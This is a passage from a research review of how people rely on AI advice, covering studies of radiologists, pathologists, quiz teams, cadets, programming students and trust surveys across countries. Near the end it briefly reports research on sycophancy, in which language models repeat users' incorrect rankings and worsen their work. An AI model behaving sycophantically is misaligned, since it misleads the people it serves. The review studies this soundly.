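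The 11 decisions are also an unusual kind of under-reliance, because the doctor had given the same right answer as the AI and then abandoned it. Some doctors may simply have changed their minds when they watched the video again.

The under-reliance and over-reliance rates defined earlier give a less dramatic result. When the AI was right and a doctor's first answer was wrong, experts kept the wrong answer in 41 of 57 cases (72%) and non-experts in 113 of 183 (62%), so both groups rejected most of the correct advice they needed. The gap between them could easily be chance, especially with four experts. When the AI was wrong and the first answer was right, experts switched in 5 of 18 cases (28%) and non-experts in 15 of 52 (29%). When the researchers later asked doctors why they had disregarded the AI, many could say only that it "did not feel right".

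The three medical studies can be compared by how often doctors ended up with the wrong answer:

| | Right advice, more expert | Right advice, less expert | Wrong advice, more expert | Wrong advice, less expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues | about 10% | about 25% | about 50% | about 62% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 18% | 20% | 55% | 80% |
| Roser and colleagues | 19% | 19% | 67% | 63% |

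The less expert doctors did clearly worse with wrong advice in two of the three studies, and the more expert doctors did not do clearly worse with right advice in any of them. But this comparison can hide under-reliance among experts. They make fewer mistakes to begin with, so they can reject a larger share of corrections and still make no more errors overall than novices. This may have happened in the Barrett's study, where experts had a higher under-reliance rate but the same 19% of wrong answers.

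### Experience, skill and confidence

Experience may also affect reliance on AI among specialists. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology professionals estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates shown. Reliance, scored from 0 (keeping the first estimate) to 1 (adopting the AI's), averaged 0.51. It fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience (under 5 years, 5–10, 10–15 and over 15). That implies a difference of about 0.18 between the least and most experienced groups, although the least experienced group had only two participants.

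Relying less on the AI was not necessarily a mistake in this experiment, because the AI was highly accurate on about half the images but made substantial errors on the rest. The researchers checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for a particular DNA test. Participants switched to the AI's side of that threshold 67 times, and 38 of those switches replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The comparison by experience pools cases where the AI's advice was good with cases where it was bad, so it can't show whether the most experienced participants relied on the AI too little or the least experienced too much.

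The quiz tournament in *AI, Take the Wheel* separates the two errors. Each team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI systems, then made a final choice. Strong teams under-relied on the AI and weak teams over-relied on it. Confidence is a likely reason. Teams that were confident in a wrong answer failed to adopt an available right one 16.9% of the time, compared with 1.1% for teams that were unsure. Teams that were unsure of a right answer switched to a wrong one 8.8% of the time, compared with 1.3% for confident teams. If better players are confident more often, they will tend to under-rely on AI even if they treat it the same way as equally confident weaker players.

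Teams could also "mute" an AI teammate to stop it from answering certain questions on its own. Eight of the nine teams gained points by doing this. The exception was a strong team that muted its AI too much.

But the contrast between strong and weak teams depends on very few mistakes. The published rates amount to about 39 cases of under-reliance and 11 of over-reliance across nine teams, so one or two mistakes could change how a team looked. All 23 players were also experienced, so the weak teams were not novices. The study also found that better players were better calibrated than weaker ones, so they were not worse in every respect at judging when to rely on AI.

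In a larger experiment, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with AI predictions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) reports that the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. This supports the claim that experts under-use AI, but it can't show that they do so more than other people, because all the participants were radiologists. In the datasets pooled by Berger and colleagues, people in general also rejected most of the correct advice that contradicted them.

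### Five years with one AI tool

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied what radiologists did with AI in their daily work when diagnosing pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. More than 30% of untreated patients die, compared with fewer than 10% of treated patients. To find a clot, a radiologist searches hundreds of cross-sectional images for dark areas inside bright blood vessels.

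The data cover 117,063 scans of 84,640 patients, signed off by 389 radiologists at eight sites of an American academic health system between 2012 and 2024. The sites all adopted the same AI tool at different times between August 2019 and July 2022, so nearly half the scans were taken before it arrived. The comparisons between radiologists and the AI use 53,880 later scans, read by 169 radiologists.

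For each scan, the tool reports either a clot or no clot. If it finds one, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows an orange alert, with an image of the suspicious area. The typical radiologist had already opened almost every scan before the alert arrived, so in practice the tool served as a second opinion.

Radiologists agreed with 97% of the tool's negative results but only 84% of its flags. They rejected about 30% of flags in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. Radiologists may have learned that the tool was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also suggest that hospitals may encourage doctors to follow the AI, to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits. Staff changes or improvements to the tool's interface could also explain some of the fall.

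Rejection rates varied widely between radiologists. In the first year, the 5% who disagreed most with the tool rejected at least 65% of its flags. That threshold fell to 30% by year two, then rose to about 50% by year five. The median rejection rate fell from about 20% to zero over the same period, so by year five at least half the radiologists were accepting every flag.

Experience doesn't clearly explain these differences. Radiologists who had left medical school within the past five years rejected 16.6% of flags, compared with 12.8% for those with 6 to 10 years' experience, 14.9% for 11 to 20 years and 19.4% for 21 years or more. Differences this large could be due to chance (p = 0.50), and the number of scans a radiologist had read made no clear difference either. The data don't rule out a modest effect, because the estimated increase of 0.18 percentage points per year is uncertain enough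 to allow for anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 10 points over 20 years. The study also compares only radiologists who sign final reports, so it provides little evidence about how specialists differ from novices.

Women rejected 11.6% of flags and men 18.0%, a difference of about 6 points (p = 0.037). The experience groups that rejected the most and the fewest flags differed by about the same amount. The comparison includes only 45 women and 101 men, and the researchers tested many other characteristics, so the result should be confirmed in other studies. It also doesn't show whether women accepted too many flags or men too few.

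### Skipping alerts and inspecting them

The clearest pattern concerned how radiologists used the alerts. The software recorded whether a radiologist moved the cursor over the suspicious image before signing the report. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues divided 153 radiologists into four groups by how often they did this:

| Group | Average share of alerts inspected | Share of flags rejected |
|---|---|---|
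| Lowest | 8.3% | 19.1% |
| Second | 17.8% | 12.3% |
| Third | 26.3% | 9.1% |
| Highest | 44.5% | 19.2% |

Radiologists who inspected the fewest alerts and those who inspected the most rejected almost the same share of flags. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest the two groups had different reasons. The first group may have skipped the alerts and relied on their own reading, while the second looked closely at the AI's evidence and found grounds to reject it.

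If that is right, two radiologists who reject the AI's advice equally often may need different help. One who never looks at the AI's evidence might benefit from looking, while one who already studies it might need better evidence or no help at all. But cursor movements are a crude measure of attention, because a radiologist can examine the clot on the original scan without touching the alert. People may also inspect an alert closely because they already doubt it, rather than reject it because they inspected it.

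### Why agreement is not accuracy

None of these figures measures how often the radiologists were right, because the study took their diagnoses from their own reports and no independent panel reviewed the scans. The fall in their rejection rate from 30% to 12% could therefore be an improvement or a sign of over-trust. If 12% of the tool's flags were false, the radiologists would have started out too sceptical and moved to about the right rejection rate. If 30% were false, they would have started at the right rate and become too trusting.

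The tool's share of false flags can't be worked out from published accuracy figures for similar tools. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a review in which such tools correctly identified 88% of scans with clots and 86% of scans without. If 10% of patients had clots, a tool with that accuracy would flag about 21% of scans, and fewer than half of its flags would be right. The tool in the study flagged only 10.7% of scans, so it must have worked differently.

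Follow-up scans give some hints about whether radiologists were right to reject the AI's flags. Of the 35,896 patients whose first scan went through the AI, 1,375 had another within 30 days. The percentages suggest that radiologists had rejected the AI's flag on the first scan for about 26 of these patients. On the second scan, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot in about 17 cases and that there was one in about 8. Some of those 8 patients may have had a clot that the radiologist missed, but others may have developed one later. Doctors also don't choose patients for a second scan at random.

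Death rates are no better as a test. The paper describes them as roughly unchanged, and the one-year rate barely changed, but 30-day mortality rose from 4.3% to 5.1% after the tool was introduced. The later period included the pandemic and a much larger share of emergency patients, so the rise is not good evidence against the tool. The overall death rates also don't show whether radiologists were right about which flags to reject.

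The study also lacks the radiologists' first answers, so a radiologist who accepts nearly every flag may have found the same clots herself. In *Under what influence*, a 2026 analysis of four experiments with 330 clinicians, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues argue that agreement is a poor measure of what AI contributes. Clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81% of cases, but the AI's effect on decision quality varied widely between experiments. When clinicians in the MRI experiment were wrong and the AI was right, they were much more likely to keep their answer than to correct it.

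### Differences between equally experienced people

The hospital data probably exaggerate how much radiologists differ, because many of them saw very few flags. The 44 who read the fewest scans read only 300 between them, which at the average rate would have produced about 32 flags, or fewer than one each. A radiologist who sees two flags and has a 16% chance of rejecting each will reject at least one 29% of the time, and would then look like a committed sceptic in the data, with a rejection rate of at least 50%. The 42 busiest radiologists probably saw an average of around 100 flags each, so the spread among them would be more informative, but the paper doesn't report it separately.

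The same problem affects the individual results of Gaube and colleagues. They found that 28% of radiologists gave a wrong diagnosis every time they received wrong advice, while another 28% never did. Chance could produce most of this apparent division between gullible and critical radiologists, because each received only two pieces of wrong advice. If every radiologist had had the same 50% chance of getting each case wrong, about 25% would have got both wrong and about 25% both right. Chance would also help explain why none of the traits the researchers measured predicted who followed wrong advice.

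However, some of the differences between people with similar expertise are real. In the screening experiment by von Felten and colleagues, some participants leaned heavily towards over-using the AI's advice and others towards under-using it. Each participant made 60 diagnoses with the same tool, so chance is a much less plausible explanation. Most were laypeople in medicine, so differences in medical expertise can't explain much of the split.

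Even where expertise clearly affects how much people rely on advice, it explains only part of the variation. In the forecasting experiment by Logg and colleagues, being a professional accounted for about 8% of the variation in how much weight people gave to advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that experience accounted for about a quarter of the variation in average reliance between participants, though the true share could be anywhere from a few per cent to about half.

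Expertise therefore seems to shift the balance between over-using and under-using AI advice, but years of experience are a weak guide to which error a person is more likely to make. Less experienced doctors are often easier to mislead, and experienced people often give advice less weight. But very experienced radiologists followed many wrong suggestions in the mammography study, and non-experts in the Barrett's study rejected most of the right advice that could have corrected them.

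## Does knowing more about AI make people rely on it more accurately?

Skill at a task only partly explains why people rely on AI so differently. How much they know about AI may also explain some of the difference. If ignorance leads some people to trust AI too much and others too little, teaching everyone how AI works might reduce both errors.

There is only weak evidence that knowing more about AI makes people rely on it more accurately. In one experiment, a group that knew much more about AI than the public also followed wrong advice much less often, but their knowledge of AI doesn't seem to have been the reason. There is even less evidence that such knowledge makes people better at accepting correct advice.

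Studies of this question also measure different things. AI literacy is knowledge measured by a test, such as a quiz on how AI works. Familiarity is having heard or read about AI, and experience is having used or programmed it. Self-rated understanding is how much people think they know. The same person can rate high on one of these measures and low on another.

### Feeling that you understand AI

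In the summer of 2026, a team led by researchers at Rutgers University asked 5,154 American adults whether they understood the basics of how AI works, then had them judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 82% of people who used AI every day said they understood the basics, compared with 59% of all adults. Yet daily users judged 49% of the statements correctly, about the same as the 48% average for all adults.

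Daily users made up 27% of the sample, so these figures imply that about half of the other respondents said they understood the basics. Daily users were therefore about 30 percentage points ahead in confidence but only one or two points ahead in knowledge.

A score near 50% doesn't necessarily mean that people were guessing. In the 2024 version of the quiz, described in Rutgers' *Survey Highlights an Emerging Divide Over Artificial Intelligence in the U.S*, people could also answer "not sure", which earned no points. If the 2026 quiz had the same option, someone who knew half the answers and chose "not sure" for the rest would also have scored 50%.

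Katherine Ognyanova, who co-wrote the 2026 report, suggests that using AI raises people's confidence much faster than their knowledge. That may be right, but people who already feel confident with technology may also be quicker to start using AI every day. Saying you understand the basics also doesn't mean you think you can spot mistakes. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll from the same summer, only 20% of American adults said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate.

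### An experiment with aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how people with different backgrounds in AI respond to its advice. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten real rounds, in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer and some features of the aircraft were hidden. In most of the real rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer.

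Horowitz and Kahn measured AI background with an index from 0 to 1, weighted 40% on familiarity, 40% on experience and 20% on tested knowledge. Knowledge got less weight because the two quiz questions were so hard that only 25 of the 9,016 respondents got both fully right.

They expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who knew a little to follow it too readily, and people who knew a lot to do neither. This prediction was based on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The predicted chance of switching answers after AI advice did rise and then fall:

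| | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Tested knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The fall in the combined index is less certain than it looks in the table. The published coefficients imply that the 16% is a prediction for someone who scores 1 on the index, but nobody scored above 0.9. At 0.9, the same coefficients give about 19%, barely below the 20% at the bottom of the index. There are also few people at the top of the knowledge curve, with only 25 getting full marks.

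The fitted curve peaks at an index score of about 0.42, while the average respondent scored 0.23. According to the model, then, most people were on the rising part of the curve, where more background goes with more switching. (The unadjusted averages peak earlier, near the middle of the sample.)

The experiment also doesn't show that overconfidence caused the peak, because none of the three measures captures how well people thought they understood AI.

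### Why switching is not the same as error

A switching rate can't show over-reliance, though Horowitz and Kahn call the peak of the curve automation bias. The rate counts changes from wrong answers to right ones together with changes from right to wrong, and it includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. The experiment assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the AI was right about half the time.

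There is also no obvious rate at which participants should have switched. On average, they got 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance. If they did about as well in the real rounds, the AI was right in about 47% of the cases where it disagreed with them. Someone who couldn't tell right advice from wrong would then be wrong in 47% of disagreements if they never switched and 53% if they always did, so it would make almost no difference whether they switched 16% or 25% of the time.

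In an appendix, Horowitz and Kahn looked at switches that either corrected a wrong answer or spoiled a right one. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of these switches that were corrections rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This is the best sign in the experiment that AI background goes with better use of advice. But the figure covers only people who switched, so it leaves out those who rejected right advice and kept a wrong answer.

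Participants' skill at the task seemed to matter about as much as their background in AI. Those who got every practice round right switched answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

### When sceptics hear that a system is well tested

Horowitz and Kahn told some participants that the AI had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task, and others that it was still being tested and trained. They also measured participants' general trust in AI with seven statements, such as "I find artificial intelligence sinister". Participants with above-average trust switched substantially more often when told the AI was well tested. The description made little difference to those with below-average trust.

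This wasn't a mistake in the experiment, because the "extensively tested" AI was wrong just as often as the other one, though participants couldn't have known that. But good test results are a sensible reason to rely more on a real system. If sceptics ignore them, publishing the results may mainly increase reliance among people who already trust AI.

### Cadets at West Point

A later experiment gave the same task to people who knew more about AI. *What is Human in Judgment?*, the West Point study introduced earlier, compared 236 cadets with 702 members of the public from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets averaged 0.53 on the knowledge measure, and the comparison group averaged 0.27. About 14% of cadets answered both quiz questions correctly, compared with 0.3% of respondents in the original survey.

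*What is Human in Judgment?* reports that the public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of trials and cadets in 3.9%, but that the two groups rejected right advice at similar rates, in 45.1% and 44.4% of trials. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin conclude that whatever made cadets less likely to over-rely on AI did not also make them more willing to accept right advice.

All four percentages are easy to misread, because they appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether that advice was right or wrong. There were 1,592 such rounds for the public and 516 for the cadets. The AI was wrong in about half of them, so the rates look very different as shares of the rounds in which each error was possible:

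| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 143 | 20 |
| Share of all rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Share of rounds with wrong advice | about 18% | about 8% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 718 | 229 |
| Share of all rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Share of rounds with right advice | about 90% | about 89% |

After adjustment for other differences between the groups, the public followed wrong advice an estimated 18.2% of the time and cadets 8.3%. These estimates are close to the rough calculation in the table.

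The paper's counts of rejected right advice are too high. The public received right advice in about 800 rounds. Even if they had guessed their first answers at random, they would have been wrong in only about 400 of those rounds and so had about 400 chances to reject a correction, but the paper counts 718 rejections. On the same assumption, the cadets would have had about 130 chances, but the paper counts 229 rejections. Many of the supposed rejections must therefore be cases in which the person's first answer was right, the AI agreed, and the person kept it.

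The data don't show whether cadets under-relied on AI as much as the public did. They also can't show that rejecting correct advice was the more common error in either group, although the paper says it was.

Training that makes people less likely to follow wrong advice won't necessarily make them more likely to accept right advice. A cadet who never changed an answer would avoid over-relying on the AI, but would also miss its correct advice after making a mistake. The cadets changed their answers in about 6.5% of rounds, compared with 11.6% for the public.

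### Did knowing about AI help the cadets?

West Point teaches cadets about AI, but that teaching doesn't seem to explain their lower over-reliance. In the rounds with wrong advice, people with more AI background were no less likely to follow it. Being a cadet still made a clear difference after adjusting for AI background, trust in AI, practice scores, age and sex.

Something else about the cadets may therefore explain the result, such as their military training or the kind of person who goes to West Point. They were also much better at identifying aircraft, getting 77% right in practice compared with 52% for the public. The adjustment for practice scores should account for some of this difference, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The study had no comparison group of cadets without AI training, so it can't isolate the effect of that training.

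Timing also complicates the comparison, because the public took the survey in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and the cadets took it in May 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap doesn't matter much because the aircraft task doesn't depend on knowledge of technology and most people are still at an early stage of learning about AI. But the experiment measures how people respond to AI advice, and by 2025 a student had probably seen many more examples of AI being right and wrong, so some of the difference between cadets and the public may come from when they took the survey.

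The cadets held specific views about AI rather than trusting or distrusting it in general. They were more likely than the public to see AI as beneficial and exciting, but also more worried about its dangers. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans overall, while the reverse was true of the public. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser, human or AI, was well tested (8.5% of rounds compared with 4.6%). The young members of the public barely responded to that description.

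### Why people who know less may want AI more

Knowledge can also affect whether people want to use AI. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, tested people's knowledge of AI and found that those who knew less were more inclined to use it. Most people expected the opposite, and all 36 executives the researchers surveyed at a European insurer said they would aim AI products at customers with higher AI literacy.

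In most of their seven studies, Tully and colleagues found that people who knew more about AI were less inclined to use it. In one, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test of AI knowledge and then said how they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, on a five-point scale from not at all to submitting its work unchanged. Each extra correct answer went with a drop of 0.05 points on that scale, or about half a point for ten.

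Tully and colleagues suggest that people who know less about AI are more likely to find it magical. If an AI can predict which jokes people will find funny, someone who doesn't know how it works may think it has a sense of humour, while someone who knows that it is matching patterns will be less impressed. In their surveys, people with lower AI literacy were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe at what it could do. They were also more interested in using it, and these perceptions of magic and feelings of awe statistically accounted for much of the difference.

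People with higher AI literacy were less interested in using AI, even though they rated it as more capable and feared it less. Doubts about AI's abilities therefore don't explain their lower interest. The surveys measured literacy but didn't change it, so they can't show that teaching someone about AI would make them want it less.

These findings seem to conflict with those of Horowitz and Kahn, whose participants generally switched more as their AI background rose from low to middling. One explanation is that the seven studies measured whether people wanted to use AI, while Horowitz and Kahn measured whether people accepted its advice. The type of task may matter too. In the last of the seven studies, the relationship reversed for tasks that don't seem to require human qualities such as humour or emotion, so people who knew more about AI were keener to use it. Matching the shape of a wing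 to a guide seems closer to that kind of task than writing a love poem does.

### Does the link depend on the tool?

The link between lower literacy and greater receptivity may be narrower than the title of Tully and colleagues' paper suggests. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the one study in that paper that asked about past behaviour, in which 401 people reported how often they had used five types of AI tool in the previous six months. Tully and colleagues had averaged the answers into one score. Inouzhe Valdes separated writing assistants such as ChatGPT from the other four types (image generators, productivity tools, website design services and health apps).

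The link was strong for the four less familiar types. His model predicts a 50% chance of never having used a given tool of this kind for someone with very low AI literacy (two standard deviations below average), and an 82% chance for someone with very high literacy. For writing assistants, the chance rises only from 27% to 35%, and the relationship is not statistically significant.

There may still be a link for writing assistants. It became significant with the control variables that Tully and colleagues originally used, though it was still weaker than for the other tools. The safest reading is that people who knew less about AI were more likely to have tried several lesser-known tools, but didn't necessarily use AI more intensively.

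Careless answers could produce a similar pattern. Someone who clicks at random will do badly on a knowledge test and will choose something other than "never" on a five-point scale 80% of the time. Random answers would greatly inflate reported use of tools that most people have never tried, but would have much less effect for writing assistants, which about two thirds of the sample had used. An attention check at the start of the survey screened out four people, but it probably missed some others who answered carelessly.

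Even if people with low AI literacy do use AI more, that doesn't show how well they use it. They may encounter more AI mistakes because they try more tools, but none of these studies tested whether they accept more of those mistakes.

### Programming students who accepted almost everything

Pitts, Rani and Mildort (2026), in *Trust and Reliance on AI in Education*, measured both kinds of error. They asked 432 undergraduates in computing-related courses to predict the output of 14 short Python programs with a chatbot's help. The chatbot's recommendation was right for eight programs and deliberately wrong for six.

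The students followed 86% of the wrong recommendations and rejected only 2.4% of the right ones. Overall, they responded appropriately 61.8% of the time. Accepting every recommendation would have given them 57.1%, so their own judgement gained them less than five percentage points. They answered only after seeing each recommendation, so some may have made the same mistakes without the chatbot.

The average student rejected about one recommendation in total, and the advice was wrong in about 80% of these cases. Students would probably have done better by acting on more of their doubts, unlike the users in earlier examples, whose doubts were so unreliable that they did best to ignore them.

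Pitts and colleagues found almost no relationship between students' self-rated AI literacy and appropriate reliance (r = 0.03). Students' ratings of their own programming knowledge didn't predict appropriate reliance either. A test of AI literacy might have given a different result, since confidence and knowledge had little to do with each other in the Rutgers survey.

Students who trusted the chatbot more relied on it less appropriately (r = −0.42). Pitts and colleagues suggest that these students checked its recommendations less carefully. But they measured trust after the task, so noticing the chatbot's errors could also have lowered students' trust. The result also depends on how often the chatbot was wrong, since accepting all its advice works well when that advice is nearly always right.

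Among students with low trust, those who rated their understanding of AI higher did slightly better. The published model implies a difference of about two percentage points for each standard deviation in self-rated understanding, which is small given that one problem out of 14 is worth seven points. Among students with high trust, those who rated their understanding higher had no such advantage.

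Students don't always accept AI advice so readily. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students using ChatGPT on quiz problems, found that they ignored correct suggestions and answered wrongly in 14.6% of cases, but followed incorrect suggestions in only about 4%. They may have had fewer chances to follow incorrect suggestions, since nobody had planted mistakes in ChatGPT's answers.

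### What AI training can be expected to change

Training can raise people's scores on measures of AI literacy. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who played the role of a language model being trained averaged 55.2 on an AI literacy scale, compared with 51.4 for a control group. But evidence that training improves reliance is mixed. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy lesson helped students regulate their use of a language model in a science task. It also cites a 2025 paper co-written by Aru, which found that a short lesson did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations.

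Training people to use AI can also change the advice they get from it. Language models tend to agree with users even when they are wrong, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, found that lessons in AI literacy and prompt writing made a model less likely to repeat users' incorrect rankings. The users' errors still influenced the model's answers, though, and made both its feedback and the users' final work worse.

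General lessons about AI probably help little, partly because facts about AI rarely reveal which piece of advice is wrong. One quiz question in the aircraft experiment asked for the types of AI, and the answer was supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning. Someone could know this and still not know whether the AI had mistaken a friendly aircraft for an enemy one. It would be more useful to know that the system often fails when the aircraft's tail is hidden, or to be able to check the tail oneself.

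If the curve found by Horowitz and Kahn reflects cause and effect, a short introduction to AI could make people with no background more likely to follow AI advice, even if they already accepted too much of it. It is also possible that training would mostly make people more confident.

Training seems more likely to work if people practise on the task they will actually do, see both right and wrong advice, and find out afterwards which was which. This is an inference from what the errors have in common, since none of these experiments compared such practice with a general course. A test of any course should measure, before and after, how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. A course that taught the programming students to reject half of all recommendations at random would cut their over-reliance from 86% to 50%, but it would also cut their share of appropriate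 responses from 62% to 50%.

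## Do age, sex, education, income and country predict who trusts AI?

Surveys usually break trust in AI down by age, sex, education, income and country, but these traits leave most of the variation between individuals unexplained. People with more money or education say they trust AI more, and so do people in emerging economies. Differences by age and sex are smaller and less consistent. There is little evidence that any of these traits predict who accepts wrong advice or rejects right advice, so the survey breakdowns don't show that people who trust AI too much and people who trust it too little come from different parts of the population.

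### What Americans say

For its *AI Adoption Report* (2026), NORC asked 1,090 American adults in November 2025, "In general, how much do you trust the information provided by AI?" 5% said a lot, 45% some, 31% not much and 19% not at all. The table shows the share of each group that answered some or a lot, and roughly how much of the variation between individuals each trait accounts for.

| Trait | Some or a lot of trust | Variation accounted for |
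|---|---|---|
| Sex | Men 54%, women 46% | Under 1% |
| Age | 18–29: 55%, 30–44: 42%, 45–59: 55%, 60+: 50% | About 1% |
| Education | High school or less 41%, some college 48%, degree 61% | About 3% |
| Yearly income | Under $30,000: 35%, $30,000–60,000: 48%, $60,000–100,000: 55%, over $100,000: 58% | About 3% |
| Personal AI use | Never 20%, occasional 56%, weekly 73%, daily 80% | About 25% |

The last column is calculated from the published percentages, assuming groups of equal size except for AI use, where NORC gives the sizes. It shows how much of the variation in answers each trait accounts for, from 0% (no help in predicting a person's answer) to 100% (enough to predict everyone's answer). The figures for education and income can't be added together because graduates tend to earn more.

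Education makes one of the larger differences, but it still poorly predicts whether a given person trusts AI. If you pick one graduate and one person with a high school education or less at random, there is a 36% chance that only the graduate trusts AI information, a 16% chance that only the other person does, and a 48% chance that they give the same answer.

How often someone uses AI is a much better guide, though this is partly because people avoid tools they distrust.

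### Where the surveys disagree

Survey results on age are inconsistent. In a YouGov (2026) poll from 13 to 16 February, younger Americans were more likely than older ones to trust AI. In NORC's data, people over 60 had about average trust in AI, and those aged 30 to 44 had the least. NORC suggests this is because they know AI's limits and are old enough to have seen technology bubbles burst. But NORC didn't test this explanation, and some of the dip could be due to chance, since each age group probably had only a few hundred people.

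The surveys also disagree about sex. Russell, Smith and Cousens (2025), in *Views of AI and data centers*, surveyed 1,000 registered voters in December 2025 for Navigator, a progressive polling project, and found that 57% of men and 41% of women had a favourable view of AI. That gap is twice as large as NORC's, but a favourable view isn't the same as trust. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, ran a much larger international survey and found no difference between men and women on any of its main measures. The gap may be larger in the United States than elsewhere, or pooling all the countries may hide differences within some of them.

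Even the overall level of trust depends on the question. In YouGov's poll, 35% of Americans trusted AI a fair amount or a great deal. Three months earlier, 50% told NORC that they had some or a lot of trust. NORC asked about the information AI provides, while YouGov asked about AI itself, and "some" trust is an easier answer to give than "a fair amount".

Whether people expect AI to be good for society is a poor guide to whether they would trust its answers, such as a chatbot's advice on a tax form. In NORC's survey, 54% of adults thought AI would make American society worse over the next 20 years, and 37% thought it would make it better. Even among people who used AI every day, 31% expected it to make society worse. Women were more pessimistic than men in November (59% compared with 49%), but in August there had been almost no difference.

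### Richer people and richer countries

Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne worked with the consultancy KPMG to survey more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. The survey ran between November 2024 and January 2025, before the American polls, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). In emerging economies, 57% of people were at least somewhat willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies.

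Trust also varied with age, education and income. It was 51% among people aged 18 to 34 and 38% among those aged 55 or older. Among people with a university education it was 52%, compared with 39% among those without. The gap was largest by income, with 69% of people who reported a high income trusting AI, compared with 45% of those on middle incomes and 32% of those on low incomes.

People with higher incomes trusted AI more, but people in richer countries trusted it less. Neither comparison shows how money affects trust, because people with high incomes were also more likely to have had AI training, and countries differ in many ways besides wealth.

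Other surveys also find regional differences, but they measure different attitudes. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, which covered 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which compares several surveys, describes Southeast Asian countries as the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it. A person can be excited about AI and trust their government to regulate it without believing what a chatbot tells them.

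Trust in the companies that make AI is a separate question. Gillespie and colleagues found that 84% of people in emerging economies had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies to develop and use AI in the public interest, compared with 64% in advanced economies.

This kind of confidence may matter more than demographic traits. In a statistical model by Gillespie and colleagues, the strongest predictor of trust in AI was a combination of confidence in the institutions that develop and use it and belief that current laws make it safe (0.62, where larger numbers mean a stronger link). Expected benefits came next (0.23), followed by AI literacy, mostly self-reported (0.11), and concern about risks (−0.08). Together these explained 79% of the variation in trust. That figure is high partly because the questions were similar, since believing that institutions will use AI well and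 that the law makes it safe is already close to trusting AI.

### Six patterns of trust

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, looked beyond overall levels of trust and measured four attitudes separately:

- competence trust, such as believing that AI is reliable
- affective trust, or emotional closeness, such as seeing AI as a close friend
- belief in AI's benevolence and integrity, such as expecting it to keep a secret
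- perceived risk, such as believing that AI is deceptive

They then used latent profile analysis, which looks for groups of people with similar combinations of scores. The method assumes that the population is a mixture of hidden groups, each with its own average on every measure. If x is a person's set of four scores, the model gives the probability of seeing those scores as

p(x) = Σₖ πₖ ∏ⱼ N(xⱼ; μⱼₖ, σⱼ²)

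Here πₖ is the share of people in group k, μⱼₖ is that group's average on measure j, and N is a normal curve with variance σⱼ². A computer finds the group sizes and averages that make the observed scores most probable, then estimates how likely each person is to belong to each group. Researchers repeat this with different numbers of groups and choose the number that seems to fit the data best.

Sun and colleagues settled on six profiles among 1,426 people, about half in China and half in the United States:

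| Profile | Share | Typical scores |
|---|---|---|
| Full-spectrum low-risk trusters | 53.7% | High on every kind of trust, low perceived risk |
| Moderate trusters | 24.7% | Moderate on everything |
| Uncertain distrusters | 7.4% | Moderate competence trust, other kinds of trust low, low perceived risk |
| Rational trusters | 6.0% | High trust in competence and integrity, little emotional closeness, low perceived risk |
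| Full-spectrum distrusters | 4.6% | Low on every kind of trust, high perceived risk |
| Full-spectrum high-risk trusters | 3.7% | High on every kind of trust, high perceived risk |

People in the smallest group trusted AI in every way and still thought it dangerous or deceptive. Sun and colleagues suggest that someone might value a chatbot's emotional support but suspect the commercial motives behind it. On a questionnaire that treated trust and suspicion as opposites, that person might score the same as someone with no strong views.

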